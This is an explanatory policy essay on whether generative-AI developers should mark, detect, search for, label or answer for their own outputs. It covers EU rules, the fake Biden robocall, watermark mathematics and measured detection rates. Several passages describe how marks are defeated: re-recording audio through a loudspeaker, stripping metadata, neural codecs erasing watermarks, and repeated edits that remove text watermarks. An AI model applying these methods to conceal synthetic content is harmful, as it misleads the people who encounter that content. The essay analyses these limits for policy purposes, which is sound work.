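# Should AI developers be responsible for detecting their own outputs after release?

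## What it means for a developer to detect its own outputs

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video on request. The developer, meaning the firm whose system it is, has full control of an output while the system is making it and almost none afterwards. A user can save the file and send it on, and it may end up in a newspaper or a family chat. People who come across it there often can't tell where it came from, and the developer usually doesn't know it is there.

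Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required firms that market generative systems to mark their outputs and make them detectable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treats these as two separate obligations, and a firm must meet both to comply. Calls for developers to take responsibility cover more than these two obligations. A firm could put a hidden mark in every file and do nothing more. It could also give the public a tool for checking suspicious items, or search for its outputs itself. It might have to make sure that viewers see a notice, or pay compensation when a fake seriously harms someone. Each of these duties needs to be judged separately, because an argument that settles one can fail for another.

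### One fake recording

Suppose a political consultant wants a fake recording of a rival candidate telling supporters to stay at home on election day. The consultant subscribes to a commercial voice generator, uploads a few minutes of the candidate's speeches, types a script and downloads the result. The consultant then plays the file through a loudspeaker in the kitchen and records it on a phone, which adds an echo and some traffic noise and makes it sound like a leak. The consultant posts the new recording on a social network from an anonymous account, and within a day a million people have heard it.

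In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Biometric Update reported that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted to hiring a New Orleans street magician to make the audio. Kramer said the job took less than half an hour. The tool was a voice generator from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning start-up.

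In the invented case, one firm is both the model developer, which trained the voice model, and the system provider, which sells a product built on it. Often these are separate firms, and then the model developer may never see an individual customer. The firm that runs the service knows which account requested the script, in which voice and when, and probably whose card paid for it. It can refuse the request, embed a mark in the audio or keep a record, but it can't easily tell whether the customer is making a parody or a fraud.

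Under EU law, the consultant is a deployer, someone who uses the system professionally and under their own authority. The consultant knows everything relevant, including that the candidate never spoke the words and where the recording will go next, but is also the only person in this example with a strong reason to keep quiet.

The platform can see which account posted the clip, when, and how fast it is spreading, and it can label the clip or take it down. But its copy is a phone recording of a loudspeaker, and the file's metadata points to an ordinary phone. Listeners know even less, since they have only a familiar voice and perhaps the name of the friend who passed the clip on.

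So the firm best placed to recognise the recording is absent when people hear it, and the platform carrying it has little to recognise it by. In the New Hampshire case, journalists tried using the developer's own tool. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that Bloomberg News ran a copy of the call through ElevenLabs's public classifier, which returned a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from the company's software. After Pindrop, a firm that sells voice-fraud detection, removed the background noise and silences, the same classifier returned 84%. A moderator on ElevenLabs's support forum explained that the tool worked only on the raw file, which the public never gets.

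ElevenLabs suspended the user's account after the fake was traced to its creator, according to an unnamed source in the same article. State investigators traced the calls rather than the audio and identified a company in Texas, according to Axios' *Fake Biden robocall traced to companies in Texas, New Hampshire AG says* (2024).

### Four ways to recognise an output

Public debate tends to confuse the available methods. For *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) read 49 American and European policy documents and found "watermarking" used to mean hidden patterns alone, hidden patterns plus file data, and sometimes every means of tracing content. Here a mark is any machine-readable sign that AI made or altered an item. A watermark is one kind of mark, and a label is a notice that people can see or hear.

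Provenance metadata is a record attached to the file. When the generator exports a clip, it writes a short statement of how the clip was made and uses a secret key to sign that statement together with a digest of the clip's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check that neither has changed since. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for complying with the EU law, includes signed metadata among its requirements, and IPTC, the news industry's standards body, notes that C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the description. The record is excellent evidence while it stays attached, but it is separate from the content, so anyone can strip it off, and the consultant's phone never copied it.

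A watermark is part of the content itself. In audio, the developer adds a faint pattern at frequencies masked by louder sound, either while the model generates the speech or afterwards, and software set up to look for the pattern can later detect it. In text, the developer uses a secret key to nudge the model's choice of words. ElevenLabs began watermarking its audio in June 2026 with SynthID, a technique from Google DeepMind. The company's announcement, Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, reports that the pattern survives trimming, changes of speed and conversion to another file type. That does not establish whether it would survive being played through a loudspeaker and recorded on a phone, a route the European Commission calls the "analog hole". The Commission lists playback and re-recording among the ordinary treatments that marks should withstand, as far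 as this is feasible. Researchers who build audio watermarks are less confident in the existing ones than the firms that sell them. *CRAW* (2026) presents a new design on the grounds that neural codecs and denoisers, programs that rebuild a sound from scratch, significantly degrade earlier designs, and *SSTMark* (2026) raises a similar problem with watermarks for speech in realistic use.

A developer can also keep a record of what its system produces. A log stores the outputs themselves, while a fingerprint is a condensed description of an output that stays roughly the same when somebody crops or compresses the original. To check a suspicious clip, the developer computes the clip's fingerprint and looks for a match. This method hides nothing in the content, so the consultant has nothing to remove. ElevenLabs presumably keeps some records, since Fletcher states that the company's systems can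 trace content back to the user who generated it. But a database of what customers have made puts their privacy at risk. The European Commission treats fingerprints and logs as optional and doesn't accept them as sufficient on their own.

Forensic detection needs no preparation by the developer. An analyst, or more often a trained classifier, looks for traces that synthesis leaves in the signal. Pindrop used this method on the Biden call, comparing the audio with 122 text-to-speech systems. It concluded, with 99% likelihood, that the source was ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". The qualification matters because a rival's generator built in the same way may leave the same traces. The traces also change from one model to the next, and ElevenLabs concedes that its classifier works only on audio from its older models. When the European Commission published its code in June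 2026, it judged forensic methods too immature to meet the legal standard.

### A narrower question than "did AI make this?"

Own-output detection means testing whether a particular developer's system made an item. This is a much narrower question than whether any AI made it, and usually an easier one, because the developer can prepare evidence beforehand by putting something in its outputs to look for later. It can't do that for a rival's system or for a model that somebody runs at home, so a duty to recognise all AI content would require forensic work on output from systems it doesn't control.

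A negative result from such a narrow tool is hard to interpret. According to the documentation page ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*, the company's current tool looks for an ElevenLabs watermark and uses the old classifier if it finds none. ElevenLabs says the tool can't read other firms' watermarks, even SynthID watermarks from Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI, which use the same underlying technique. Third-party models used through ElevenLabs' own website generally leave no watermark. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, audio that the company's systems made before June 2026 has no watermark either, and that includes the Biden call.

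So when the tool finds nothing, the clip may be a genuine recording, a competitor's output, ElevenLabs audio from 2025, or more recent ElevenLabs audio with the watermark removed. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) makes the same point about text: a negative result does not establish that a human wrote it. The paper proposes that detectors return "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive".

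A positive result connects an item with a system. Delbianco and colleagues add that it doesn't establish who submitted, edited or endorsed the item. If the candidate's own staff had used the voice generator to narrate a campaign video with the candidate's approval, the detector would have returned the same positive result as for the consultant's fake.

### The five duties

A developer might owe any of the following:

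1. To mark outputs: to put a machine-readable sign in or on each item before it leaves the system.
2. To supply a detector: to give other people a way of checking whether a given item came from the system.
3. To search for outputs: to look for them where they circulate, without waiting for anyone to submit an item.
4. To have outputs labelled: to see that a notice reaches the people who see or hear an item, in the place where they do so.
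5. To answer for harm: to pay compensation or a penalty when an output passes as genuine and somebody suffers for it.

Marking would have required the least work from the voice generator's developer. The developer would have had to sign the file that the consultant downloaded and embed a watermark in the speech, with no further work after the download. The signature is useless for this particular recording, so detection would depend entirely on the watermark.

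People use a detector only when they have a doubt. A reporter or the candidate's press office uploads the kitchen recording, and the developer's tool has to return an answer they can understand. A duty to provide such a tool is worth little without a performance standard, since ElevenLabs had a public detector in January 2024 and it returned 2%. Developers may also mark their outputs without offering a public way to detect the marks. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues found that Google and Meta were using hidden watermarks, but found no public detector for either.

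Searching, by contrast, would have required the developer to find the clip among everything people posted that day, on a network it doesn't own, before anyone complained. The developer, a voice company, would have needed access to the platform's content and would have routinely inspected strangers' posts. European law requires much less: on the European Commission's reading, the developer must have a means of detection ready for when somebody wants to check an item.

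The developer has even less control over labelling. It could offer customers a button that adds a spoken notice to the audio, as the European Commission encourages, but the consultant would decline to use it. It could add the notice to every clip, but this would annoy audiobook narrators, and the consultant would cut it out with an audio editor. A label beside the play button would require the platform's cooperation, because the platform decides what appears there.

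The duty to answer for harm does not require the developer to take any particular action. It would have applied after the election, when the candidate sued, and depending on the rule, the developer might have had to pay even if it had marked the file perfectly. A firm facing that risk might invest in better watermarks, or it might refuse to clone politicians' voices at all if that were cheaper.

### Hard cases

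All five definitions require an item to have come from the developer's system. This condition is clear enough for a cloned voice but harder to apply to other items.

When someone takes a screenshot of a generated image, the phone writes a new file without the signed metadata, although nobody has tampered with anything and the picture looks the same. The image still seems to be the developer's output, so a developer who attached only metadata has marked the file but not the picture people pass on. The European Commission takes much the same view. Firms that sign its code must generally add a watermark as well as metadata to images, audio and video, and the marking should survive operations such as screenshots.

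A tenant might write a letter to the landlord and have a chatbot correct the spelling. The chatbot generated every word of the corrected version, so a search of its logs would find a perfect match. A watermark detector would probably find almost nothing, because watermarking depends on the model's freedom to choose between words, and proofreading leaves it hardly any. The watermark detector is the weaker method, but its result is better here because the tenant wrote the letter. The European Commission exempts grammar correction and minor polishing from marking, but not changes that affect meaning, style or intent. "Output" therefore has to mean content that the system substantially supplied, though the boundary will remain blurred.

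Translation is a harder case. One firm's model writes an article in English, and a second firm's model translates it into Spanish. The first firm's watermark was in the choice of English words, none of which remain. The second firm's model chose every Spanish word, yet the European Commission lists AI translation among the minor alterations that need no mark. A wholly synthetic article can therefore reach readers unmarked without either firm having clearly broken a rule. The article is still in substance the first firm's output, but that firm has little chance of recognising it, except perhaps by translating it back into English and searching a log. The second firm could easily mark the translation, but it would mark translations of human writing the same way, so readers could not tell from the mark whether a person or a model wrote the original.

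When a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters, it can be unclear whose output an item is. Suppose somebody downloads an image model, retrains it on new pictures, deletes the watermarking step and makes a fake photograph. The original developer has no log of the photograph and no mark in it, and can't withdraw the copied model. It is a big stretch to call the photograph the developer's own output when the developer has no control over it. If a company does the retraining and puts the result into service under its own name, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new system, while the first firm stays responsible for the original. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with video, proposed that whoever first releases a model build marking in during training, that whoever retrains it preserve the marking where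 technically feasible, and that the sites hosting models make sure copies keep their marking or gain some. This division seems about right for companies, but it doesn't address a person with an altered copy on a laptop, whom none of these parties can reach.

Content can also outlast the company that made it. If the voice generator's developer goes bankrupt in 2030, its clips may carry a watermark that only its own software can read. Other people could still check signed metadata in an open format without the firm's help. For other marks, the European Commission offers a partial remedy by requiring a signatory that shuts down its detector without a replacement to give the supervising authorities confidential access to it, so that they can test old material. An authority could then check the candidate's recording, but a reporter could not. Nobody would take over the firm's duty to search for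 its outputs, and the candidate would have to claim damages alongside the firm's other creditors.

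## What a developer can and cannot detect

Developers should not be required to detect what nobody can detect, so each duty depends partly on what is technically possible. This varies greatly with the kind of content. An image has millions of pixels in which to hide an identifying pattern, while a short piece of code may have almost nowhere to hide one. Text is the hardest of the common media to mark, but the mathematics of marking is clearest for text.

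### How a key marks text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark changes how the software makes that pick.

Google watermarks the text of its Gemini chatbot with SynthID-Text, a method that Dathathri, See and colleagues set out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in August 2026 that it would use a version of the same method. One example in Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) is a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model thinks "grey" and "overcast" are equally good ways to continue. In its simplest form, the method then works like this:

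1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a number, called a seed.
2. From the seed it calculates a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. Without the key, these scores look random.
3. It draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it picks either at random.

For example, "grey" might score 1 here and "overcast" 0. After a different four tokens the scores could easily be reversed, so over many sentences each word appears about as often as it would in unmarked text. Readers don't notice the difference. When Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01%.

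To check a text, the developer repeats the calculation. For each token, the detector works out the seed from the key and the four preceding tokens, then looks up the token's score. Then it averages the scores. It doesn't need to run the language model, so checking takes little compute. If a person or another firm's model wrote the text, each score is effectively equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the average should be close to 0.5. Marked text has a higher average because the software kept choosing tokens that scored 1.

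The increase in the average score depends on how much choice the model had. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, half the time the software draws the same word twice, and that word scores 1 in half of those cases. The other half of the time it draws both words, and the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, which happens in a quarter of those cases. The average score is therefore half of 0.5 plus half of 0.75, or 0.625. The detector looks for this excess over 0.5, which is 0.125 here.

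In general the bias is (1 − C)/4, where C is the probability that two draws produce the same token. If the model gives one word a 90% probability and a single alternative the other 10%, C is 0.82 and the bias drops to 0.045. If one word has a 100% probability, the bias is zero. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's most famous work, *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". A watermark can't influence the choice of that word, and similar cases are common in code, sums and short factual answers.

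### How much text a detector needs

A single score tells the detector almost nothing, since unmarked tokens also score 1 half the time. The detector has to tell a slightly unfair coin from a fair one, and for that it needs many tosses. Delbianco and colleagues give a formula for a number of tokens that is always enough. When the developer wants the same limit on both kinds of error, it simplifies to:

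n = 2 ln(1/α) ÷ (ε × s)²

Here n is the number of tokens, ε is the average bias, and s is the share of that bias that remains after somebody edits the text. The limit α applies to both the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly attributes to the system and the share of marked texts that it misses.

With a bias of 0.125, no editing and a 1% limit on both error rates, the formula gives a required length of about 590 tokens, or a little over 400 English words. The detector sets its threshold at 0.5625, halfway between the two expected averages, and attributes any text with a higher average to the system.

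Now suppose an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random. Each score depends on five tokens, the token itself and the four that produced its seed, so one changed token can spoil five scores. A score survives only if all five tokens do, with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. The detector can't identify the spoiled scores, so it averages them with the good ones, and the bias shrinks to 59% of what it was. The formula divides by the square of the bias, so the text required nearly triples, to about 1,690 tokens.

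A developer can easily underestimate how much text it needs by assuming that it only has to make up for the good scores lost to editing. With 59% of the scores still good, this assumption gives a figure of about 1,000 tokens. In simulations, Delbianco and colleagues found that the same assumption overstates the editing a watermark can tolerate by a factor of nearly two. For one kind of text with 4,000 scores, it would lead a developer to promise detection after an editor had replaced 36% of the tokens, when the real limit was 20%.

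These figures are a conservative bound for a scheme with a single layer, meaning one round of choosing between two candidates. A less cautious approximation in the same paper gives about 350 tokens for the clean text and 990 for the edited one. SynthID-Text also uses more layers, and Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30. With three layers, the software draws eight candidates and runs a knockout tournament, with fresh scores in each round. More layers give more evidence per token, but 30 layers do not cut the 590 tokens to a thirtieth, because each round uses up some of the available choice, leaving less for the next. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline is unavoidable in every existing layered watermark that leaves the model's probabilities intact.

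The bound is also optimistic. It assumes that the editor swaps tokens independently and at random, while real editors delete sentences and rephrase whole paragraphs. It also assumes a bias of 0.125, which requires the equivalent of two equally likely words at every step. If the model gives one word a 90% probability at every step, the same formula requires about 4,550 tokens.

### What the published method achieves

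Measured detection rates are lower than one might hope. In *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts, once with the watermark and once without it. The models also attempted 364 programming problems, ten times each. The researchers set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the unwatermarked outputs.

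At 200 tokens, the detector caught 39% of the watermarked prose from each model. At 400 tokens, it caught 59% for Gemma and 56% for Llama. It therefore missed more than two in five unedited passages of about 300 words. One probable reason is that the models often gave nearly all the probability to a single next word. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models and models trained on human feedback tend to do this more, so better models may be harder to watermark.

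The detector barely worked on code. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random watermarked item above a random unwatermarked one, was 0.55 and 0.57 for code, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for prose. Random guessing would score 0.5. In more than a quarter of cases, the watermarked and unwatermarked versions of a program were identical because there was nothing for the watermark to change. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

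Watermarking did little damage to generated code in this experiment, although many Claude users objected in August that it would ruin such code. Gemma's watermarked programs passed their tests slightly more often than its unmarked ones, and Llama's pass rate fell by three percentage points. The bigger problem is that watermarking code gives the developer almost no benefit.

The experiment tests the published method, not any firm's deployed system. Google or Anthropic may use stronger settings, and the public software comes with a trained detector that the researchers didn't use. But a firm may also switch the watermark off more often than the public version does. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the mark where only one token would be correct. Outsiders have had no way to measure the effect.

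Short texts remain a problem even if a firm does better than this. The EU's code calls for signatories to watermark text of more than 200 tokens. Delbianco and colleagues simulated detection at about that length after an editor had replaced 10% of the tokens. The detector recognised 24% of the marked documents, and about two-thirds were inconclusive. With 3,200 scores, it recognised 90%. The simulation used only one layer, so the exact figures don't carry over to a commercial system, but a single message or product review will probably never contain much evidence.

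### Images, audio and video

Results for images are far better. Google's SynthID-Image uses one neural network to add a faint pattern to a finished picture and another to detect it later. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 images to test a version that Google offers to partners. They put the images through 30 common changes, including compression, cropping, colour adjustments and combinations of these, and set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. It found the mark in 99.98% of the altered images. With every change at its harshest setting, it found the mark in 99.72%, compared with 83% for the best rival.

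Google ran this test on its own product, but there is now some outside evidence. OpenAI also uses SynthID, as it announced in May in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Junade Ali of the Alan Turing Institute in London collected images that people had posted on X as the work of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in the week of its launch. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), Ali reports running 200 of these images and 200 genuine photographs through OpenAI's public checker.

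The checker found no provenance metadata in any of the 200 AI images, because X strips it from uploads. It found the watermark in 36. The watermark first appeared in images posted on 25 April, four days after the launch, and 36 of the 55 images posted from then on carried it. Some of the other 19 may have been older pictures that people posted late, or may not have come from the model at all, since Ali had no independent proof of their origin. The test therefore doesn't give a reliable miss rate, but it does show that an image watermark can survive posting on a social network even when all the metadata is lost.

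None of the 200 genuine photographs triggered the checker, but the sample is small. Ali calculates that the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.8%.

Metadata is still useful because an intact record can show how someone made and edited a file, while a watermark may show little more than which system produced it. OpenAI therefore uses both in its images, and Anthropic attaches signed metadata to the image files Claude produces.

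Image watermarks are harder to detect after another AI system reworks the picture. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine published watermarks, not including SynthID, on one benchmark. After an AI tool had turned marked still images into video, none of the watermarks was detectable in more than 40% of cases. The company whose tool made the video could add its own mark, so viewers might still learn that the clip was synthetic, but if the original mark was undetectable, the developer of the original image could no longer identify it as its own.

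A developer can mark each frame of a video made from scratch much as it would mark a picture, and Google does this. But Gowal and colleagues describe the research on video and audio watermarks as sparse, so 99% detection may not carry over.

Audio watermarks hold up well under the kinds of processing that engineers have traditionally worried about. *StreamMark* (2026) describes a watermark whose hidden message could be recovered with 99.97% accuracy after the researchers cut 70% of the recording, and with more than 99.89% accuracy after compression with Opus, a format common in online calls. Accuracy fell to 87% at an extremely low MP3 quality.

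Watermarks are less likely to survive newer audio software. Neural codecs rebuild a voice from scratch, and the copy may not contain the watermark. *NeuMark* (2026) points out that a mark can survive ordinary signal processing but not a neural codec, and *MerkleSpeech* (2026) cites audits in which speech-enhancement programs did similar damage. People use enhancement programs for innocent reasons, such as removing background noise from a call. As these programs spread, a developer will fail to detect more recordings that nobody meant to disguise. New designs, including *NeuMark*, aim to hide the mark in the features that codecs preserve.

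OpenAI has watermarked supported audio since July 2026, and its public checker now accepts images, audio files and PDFs. In October, it announced that it was extending its marking work to text in the EU.

### Matching against records

Logs and fingerprints work without marking the output, but for text they severely compromise privacy. Dathathri and colleagues point out that the firm would have to store every user's conversations. Catching the occasional fake does not seem to justify building such a database.

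The case is stronger for audio. Shazam uses fingerprinting to identify a song from a few seconds of noisy sound, and *MerkleSpeech* notes that such fingerprints withstand common distortions. Shazam was built to handle phone recordings of loudspeakers, so fingerprinting may be a voice company's best chance of recognising the political consultant's kitchen recording. However, a song catalogue is public, and most songs differ greatly from each other. A voice company would be comparing millions of private clips, many in the same few popular voices, and would have to show that it rarely confused them.

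### Judging content without a mark

Forensic detection is the only option when an output has no mark and no record, and its accuracy varies widely. Jia and colleagues collect results for many image detectors. One, FatFormer, was right 98% of the time on one standard test and 77% on another with different generators. SAFE scored 88% on images from generators it was not trained on, but only 59% when the subject matter changed. Several established methods detected fewer than half of the fakes that had been through a new capture process, such as re-photographing, and one detected 0.1%. Detectors often learn patterns specific to a particular generator or dataset, and those patterns disappear when somebody makes a new copy.

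Synthetic video is no easier to detect. On the hardest part of one benchmark, general-purpose AI models without special training spotted only 22 to 23% of synthetic videos. On another, with 31 generators, one detector's AUROC fell from 89% on animated still images to 61% on videos from commercial generators. *RobustSora* (2025) raises the possibility that some video detectors have learned to look for watermarks, in which case they depend on marking much more than they seem to.

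Watermarking can also interfere with forensic detection. *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports that adding a harmless watermark to recordings can expose weaknesses in forensic speech detectors. A developer that watermarks its audio could therefore make a bank's fraud detector less reliable.

The best commercial tools did better in Ali's field test. Three open detectors, all older than GPT-Image-2, ranged from one that caught 85% of the AI images but wrongly flagged 17% of the photographs to one that wrongly flagged almost no photographs but caught only 7.5% of the AI images. A commercial detector from Hive, a content-moderation firm, caught 84% and wrongly flagged none of the 200 photographs. When Ali required agreement from any two of five tools, one of which was OpenAI's checker, they caught 91.5% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 2%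 of the photographs.

To detect its own outputs, a developer must identify which system made an image, and forensic tools are worse at this than at recognising that an image is AI-generated. Of the 168 images that Hive recognised as AI-generated, it ranked GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source for 117, or 70%. It attributed at least 26 to generators from other companies, including Google. A developer has the advantage of being able to train a detector on unlimited samples of its own output, but it must retrain the detector for every new model.

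Forensic detection of text, which relies on differences between human and machine writing, has the weakest record. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy, and those differences may shrink as models improve.

### Two limits in theory

Better engineering will raise many of these figures, but two mathematical results limit how much it can raise them. Neither result shows that detection is hopeless, though people often cite both as proof.

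*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether one output is as good as another. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and that, repeated many times, can lead to a wide range of other good outputs. Such an attacker can eventually reach an unmarked output of equal quality without knowing the watermark's key. Zhang and colleagues argue that both assumptions already hold in several settings and will become easier to satisfy as models improve.

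The attacker ends up with another good answer to the same request, which need not say the same thing. That is enough for a student who wants any decent essay, but less useful to someone who needs one exact text. The theorem also doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which withstand only a stated list of changes. Where the theorem's assumptions hold, it would therefore be impossible to comply with a law that required watermarks to survive whatever a determined person did, but not with one that required them to survive compression and cropping.

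The other result applies to any detector. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) considers the task of classifying a single text as human-written or machine-written. Let d measure how much the two populations of text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The AUROC of even the best possible detector can't exceed ½ + d − d²/2. This limit is 0.875 if d is 0.5, and 0.68 if d is 0.2.

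This result means forensic detection will get harder if models really are coming to write more like people. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that any remaining difference is enough if the detector sees enough text, because the chance of error falls quickly as independent samples from the same source accumulate. Both results are correct, but the second helps an investigator with a thousand posts from one suspicious account, if a single system wrote them all, and not a teacher with one short essay.

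Watermarking partly avoids the limit on detection because the developer deliberately makes marked text differ from unmarked text. The size of that difference still limits how accurate detection can be, but it now depends on how strongly the developer marks the text and how much of the mark survives editing. If the model has no choice of words, or an editor rewrites everything, the difference falls towards zero.

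### A billion human texts

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low. Applied to a billion texts that people wrote themselves, it produces 10 million false attributions.

How much this matters depends on how many of the texts came from the system. Suppose that 10 million marked texts are mixed in with the billion human ones, and that all are about 200 tokens long. At the rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured, the detector would correctly flag 3.9 million texts and wrongly flag 10 million, so 72% of the texts it flagged would be human. Even a much better detector would wrongly flag many texts. Jia and colleagues work through a case in which 1% of items are synthetic and the detector catches 90% of them with a 1% false positive rate, and only about 48% of the flagged items are synthetic.

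The same detector can be useful to someone who already has a suspicion. If a reporter has good reason to think there is a 50% chance that a document came from a particular model, a flag from the detector raises that chance to about 97%, even though it catches only 39% of marked texts. A tool can therefore be accurate enough to check a single suspicious document but far too inaccurate to search the internet.

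The developer can also set a stricter threshold. With a watermark, this loses few detections if the texts are long enough. In the single-layer formula, cutting false positives from one in a hundred to one in a million, while still missing only 1% of marked texts, raises the required length from about 590 tokens to about 1,100. A billion human texts would then produce about a thousand false attributions. For a 200-token message, a stricter threshold means missing most of what the detector now catches.

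All of this assumes that the detector's actual error rate matches its stated one. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested a public SynthID-Text set-up that detected only 20% of its own marked texts and wrongly flagged 10 of 184 unmarked ones (5.4%), including a standard sentence from typing tests. At that rate, checking a billion human texts would produce 54 million false attributions, which might not fall evenly across languages and groups of writers.

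Detection is more accurate for images, but at the 0.1% false positive rate that Google used in its test, a billion genuine photographs would still produce a million false matches.

### Which duties are feasible for which content

A developer can mark nearly everything it generates on its own servers with little delay. In one of Google's tests, SynthID-Text slowed generation by 0.57%. Whether the mark will be useful later is a harder question, and the answer differs by kind of content.

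| Content | Marking | Supplying a detector | Searching for copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Feasible | Feasible, with few errors after ordinary handling | Possible with platforms' help, if someone checks each match |
| Video | Feasible | Probably feasible, on thinner evidence | Unproven |
| Audio | Feasible | Feasible for files close to the original, doubtful after neural processing or re-recording | Unreliable for altered copies |
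| Prose of several thousand tokens | Feasible | Feasible if editing is light and the tool can answer "inconclusive" | Only with an extremely low false positive rate |
| Prose of a few hundred tokens or less | Feasible, but the mark is weak | Most answers will be inconclusive | Not feasible |
| Code | Mostly ineffective | Not feasible with current watermarks | Not feasible |
| Output of an open-weight model that a user has altered | Beyond the developer's control | Forensic guesses only | Not feasible |

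The entries for searching concern recognition alone and leave aside access to the platforms.

Labelling AI content beside a post depends on whether the platform can read a mark identifying it as AI-generated. This is realistic for most AI images from participating firms and for some audio and video, but not for short text. If a platform relied on a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written short posts, it would mislabel millions of people's writing as AI-generated.

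A developer can pay compensation for harm caused by any kind of content, but it can be hard to show which developer should pay. An intact watermark in an image may be very good evidence. A few lines of malicious code usually contain no evidence of their origin, so the person harmed would have to rely on the developer's logs or a confession from whoever generated the code.

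## The argument for making the developer responsible, premise by premise

In 2023, a group of computer scientists proposed that no company should release a generative model to the public until it had shown it could reliably detect the model's outputs. The group included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers to warn about risks from AI. Their first version, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), was a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. It covered only new models that advanced the state of the art. Three months later, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) extended the rule to any foundation model (a large general-purpose model) intended for public use.

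### The proposal

Under the later version, the developer would have to demonstrate a detector before release and then offer it to the public for free. Anyone could upload an item and learn whether the model had generated all or part of it. For a long text, the tool would pick out suspicious passages and give each a probability, as plagiarism checkers do. For a very short one, it could return no result. The law would not prescribe a method, so the developer would have to mark its outputs only if it chose marking as its way of detecting them. It could instead search a private log of its outputs, an approach that Knott and colleagues thought deserved more attention than it was getting.

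The first premise is that forensic detection gets harder as models improve, so reliable detection comes to depend on something the developer does when the model generates the content. The second is that nobody else can do this. The conclusion is that the developer should be responsible for detection.

The first report cited GPT-2 as a precedent. OpenAI released this language model in stages between February and November 2019 while it studied possible misuse with outside partners. Classifiers identified GPT-2's text with about 95% accuracy at around 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% for versions of the model adapted to a particular subject. GPT-2 is a precedent for studying detection before release, but not really for making release depend on the result, since OpenAI set no minimum detection accuracy.

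Knott and colleagues did not settle whether the rule should cover models already on the market or models that people share through code repositories, or what counts as public use. Users would also need a single tool that queries every popular developer's detector. Knott and colleagues suggested several bodies that might run this tool but did not choose one.

The biggest gap is in the definition of "reliable". The paper requires a detector that works "in the current adversarial context", meaning against the evasion methods known at the time, but leaves the acceptable error rates to whoever interprets the law. The rule's effect depends on those rates. Because published text watermarks miss so many short passages, a strict standard would have kept most chatbots off the market unless their developers logged every conversation. A lenient standard would have accepted tools as poor as the classifier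 that missed the fake Biden call.

By the following year, the EU had agreed its AI Act, which placed a similar obligation on providers. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, therefore turned to who should use the detectors. They argued that newspapers and broadcasters have a moral duty to check everything they publish and flag what is AI-generated, and that lawmakers should consider making this a legal duty. They also wanted the law to require social media companies to check every post. These companies would flag AI content, remove networks of accounts that spread it for a common purpose, and show less from users who post large amounts of it for advertising revenue. Search engines would flag AI-generated sites or rank them lower, and would leave out those that publish a lot of AI content without disclosing it. Media companies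 would have to tell their users when no reliable detector was available.

The later paper in effect concedes that a detector does little good until someone with an audience runs it. The duty on developers still needs its own defence, which depends on four premises: people are better off knowing what is AI-generated, the developer can provide that knowledge more cheaply than anyone else, it is fair to ask the developer to do so, and the duty would reach enough harmful content to justify its cost.

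### People are better off knowing

The first report claimed that people have a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced what they are reading. The second argued more modestly that particular people need to know for particular reasons. A teacher wants to know how much a student has learned, and a patient wants to know how carefully anyone checked a piece of medical advice. Knott and colleagues compared this to food labelling, where shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but for some products their need is great enough to justify a rule.

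People can mistake information about origin for information about truth. Generated images and genuine photographs can both illustrate either true or false stories. Several recent experiments suggest that labels encourage this mistake.

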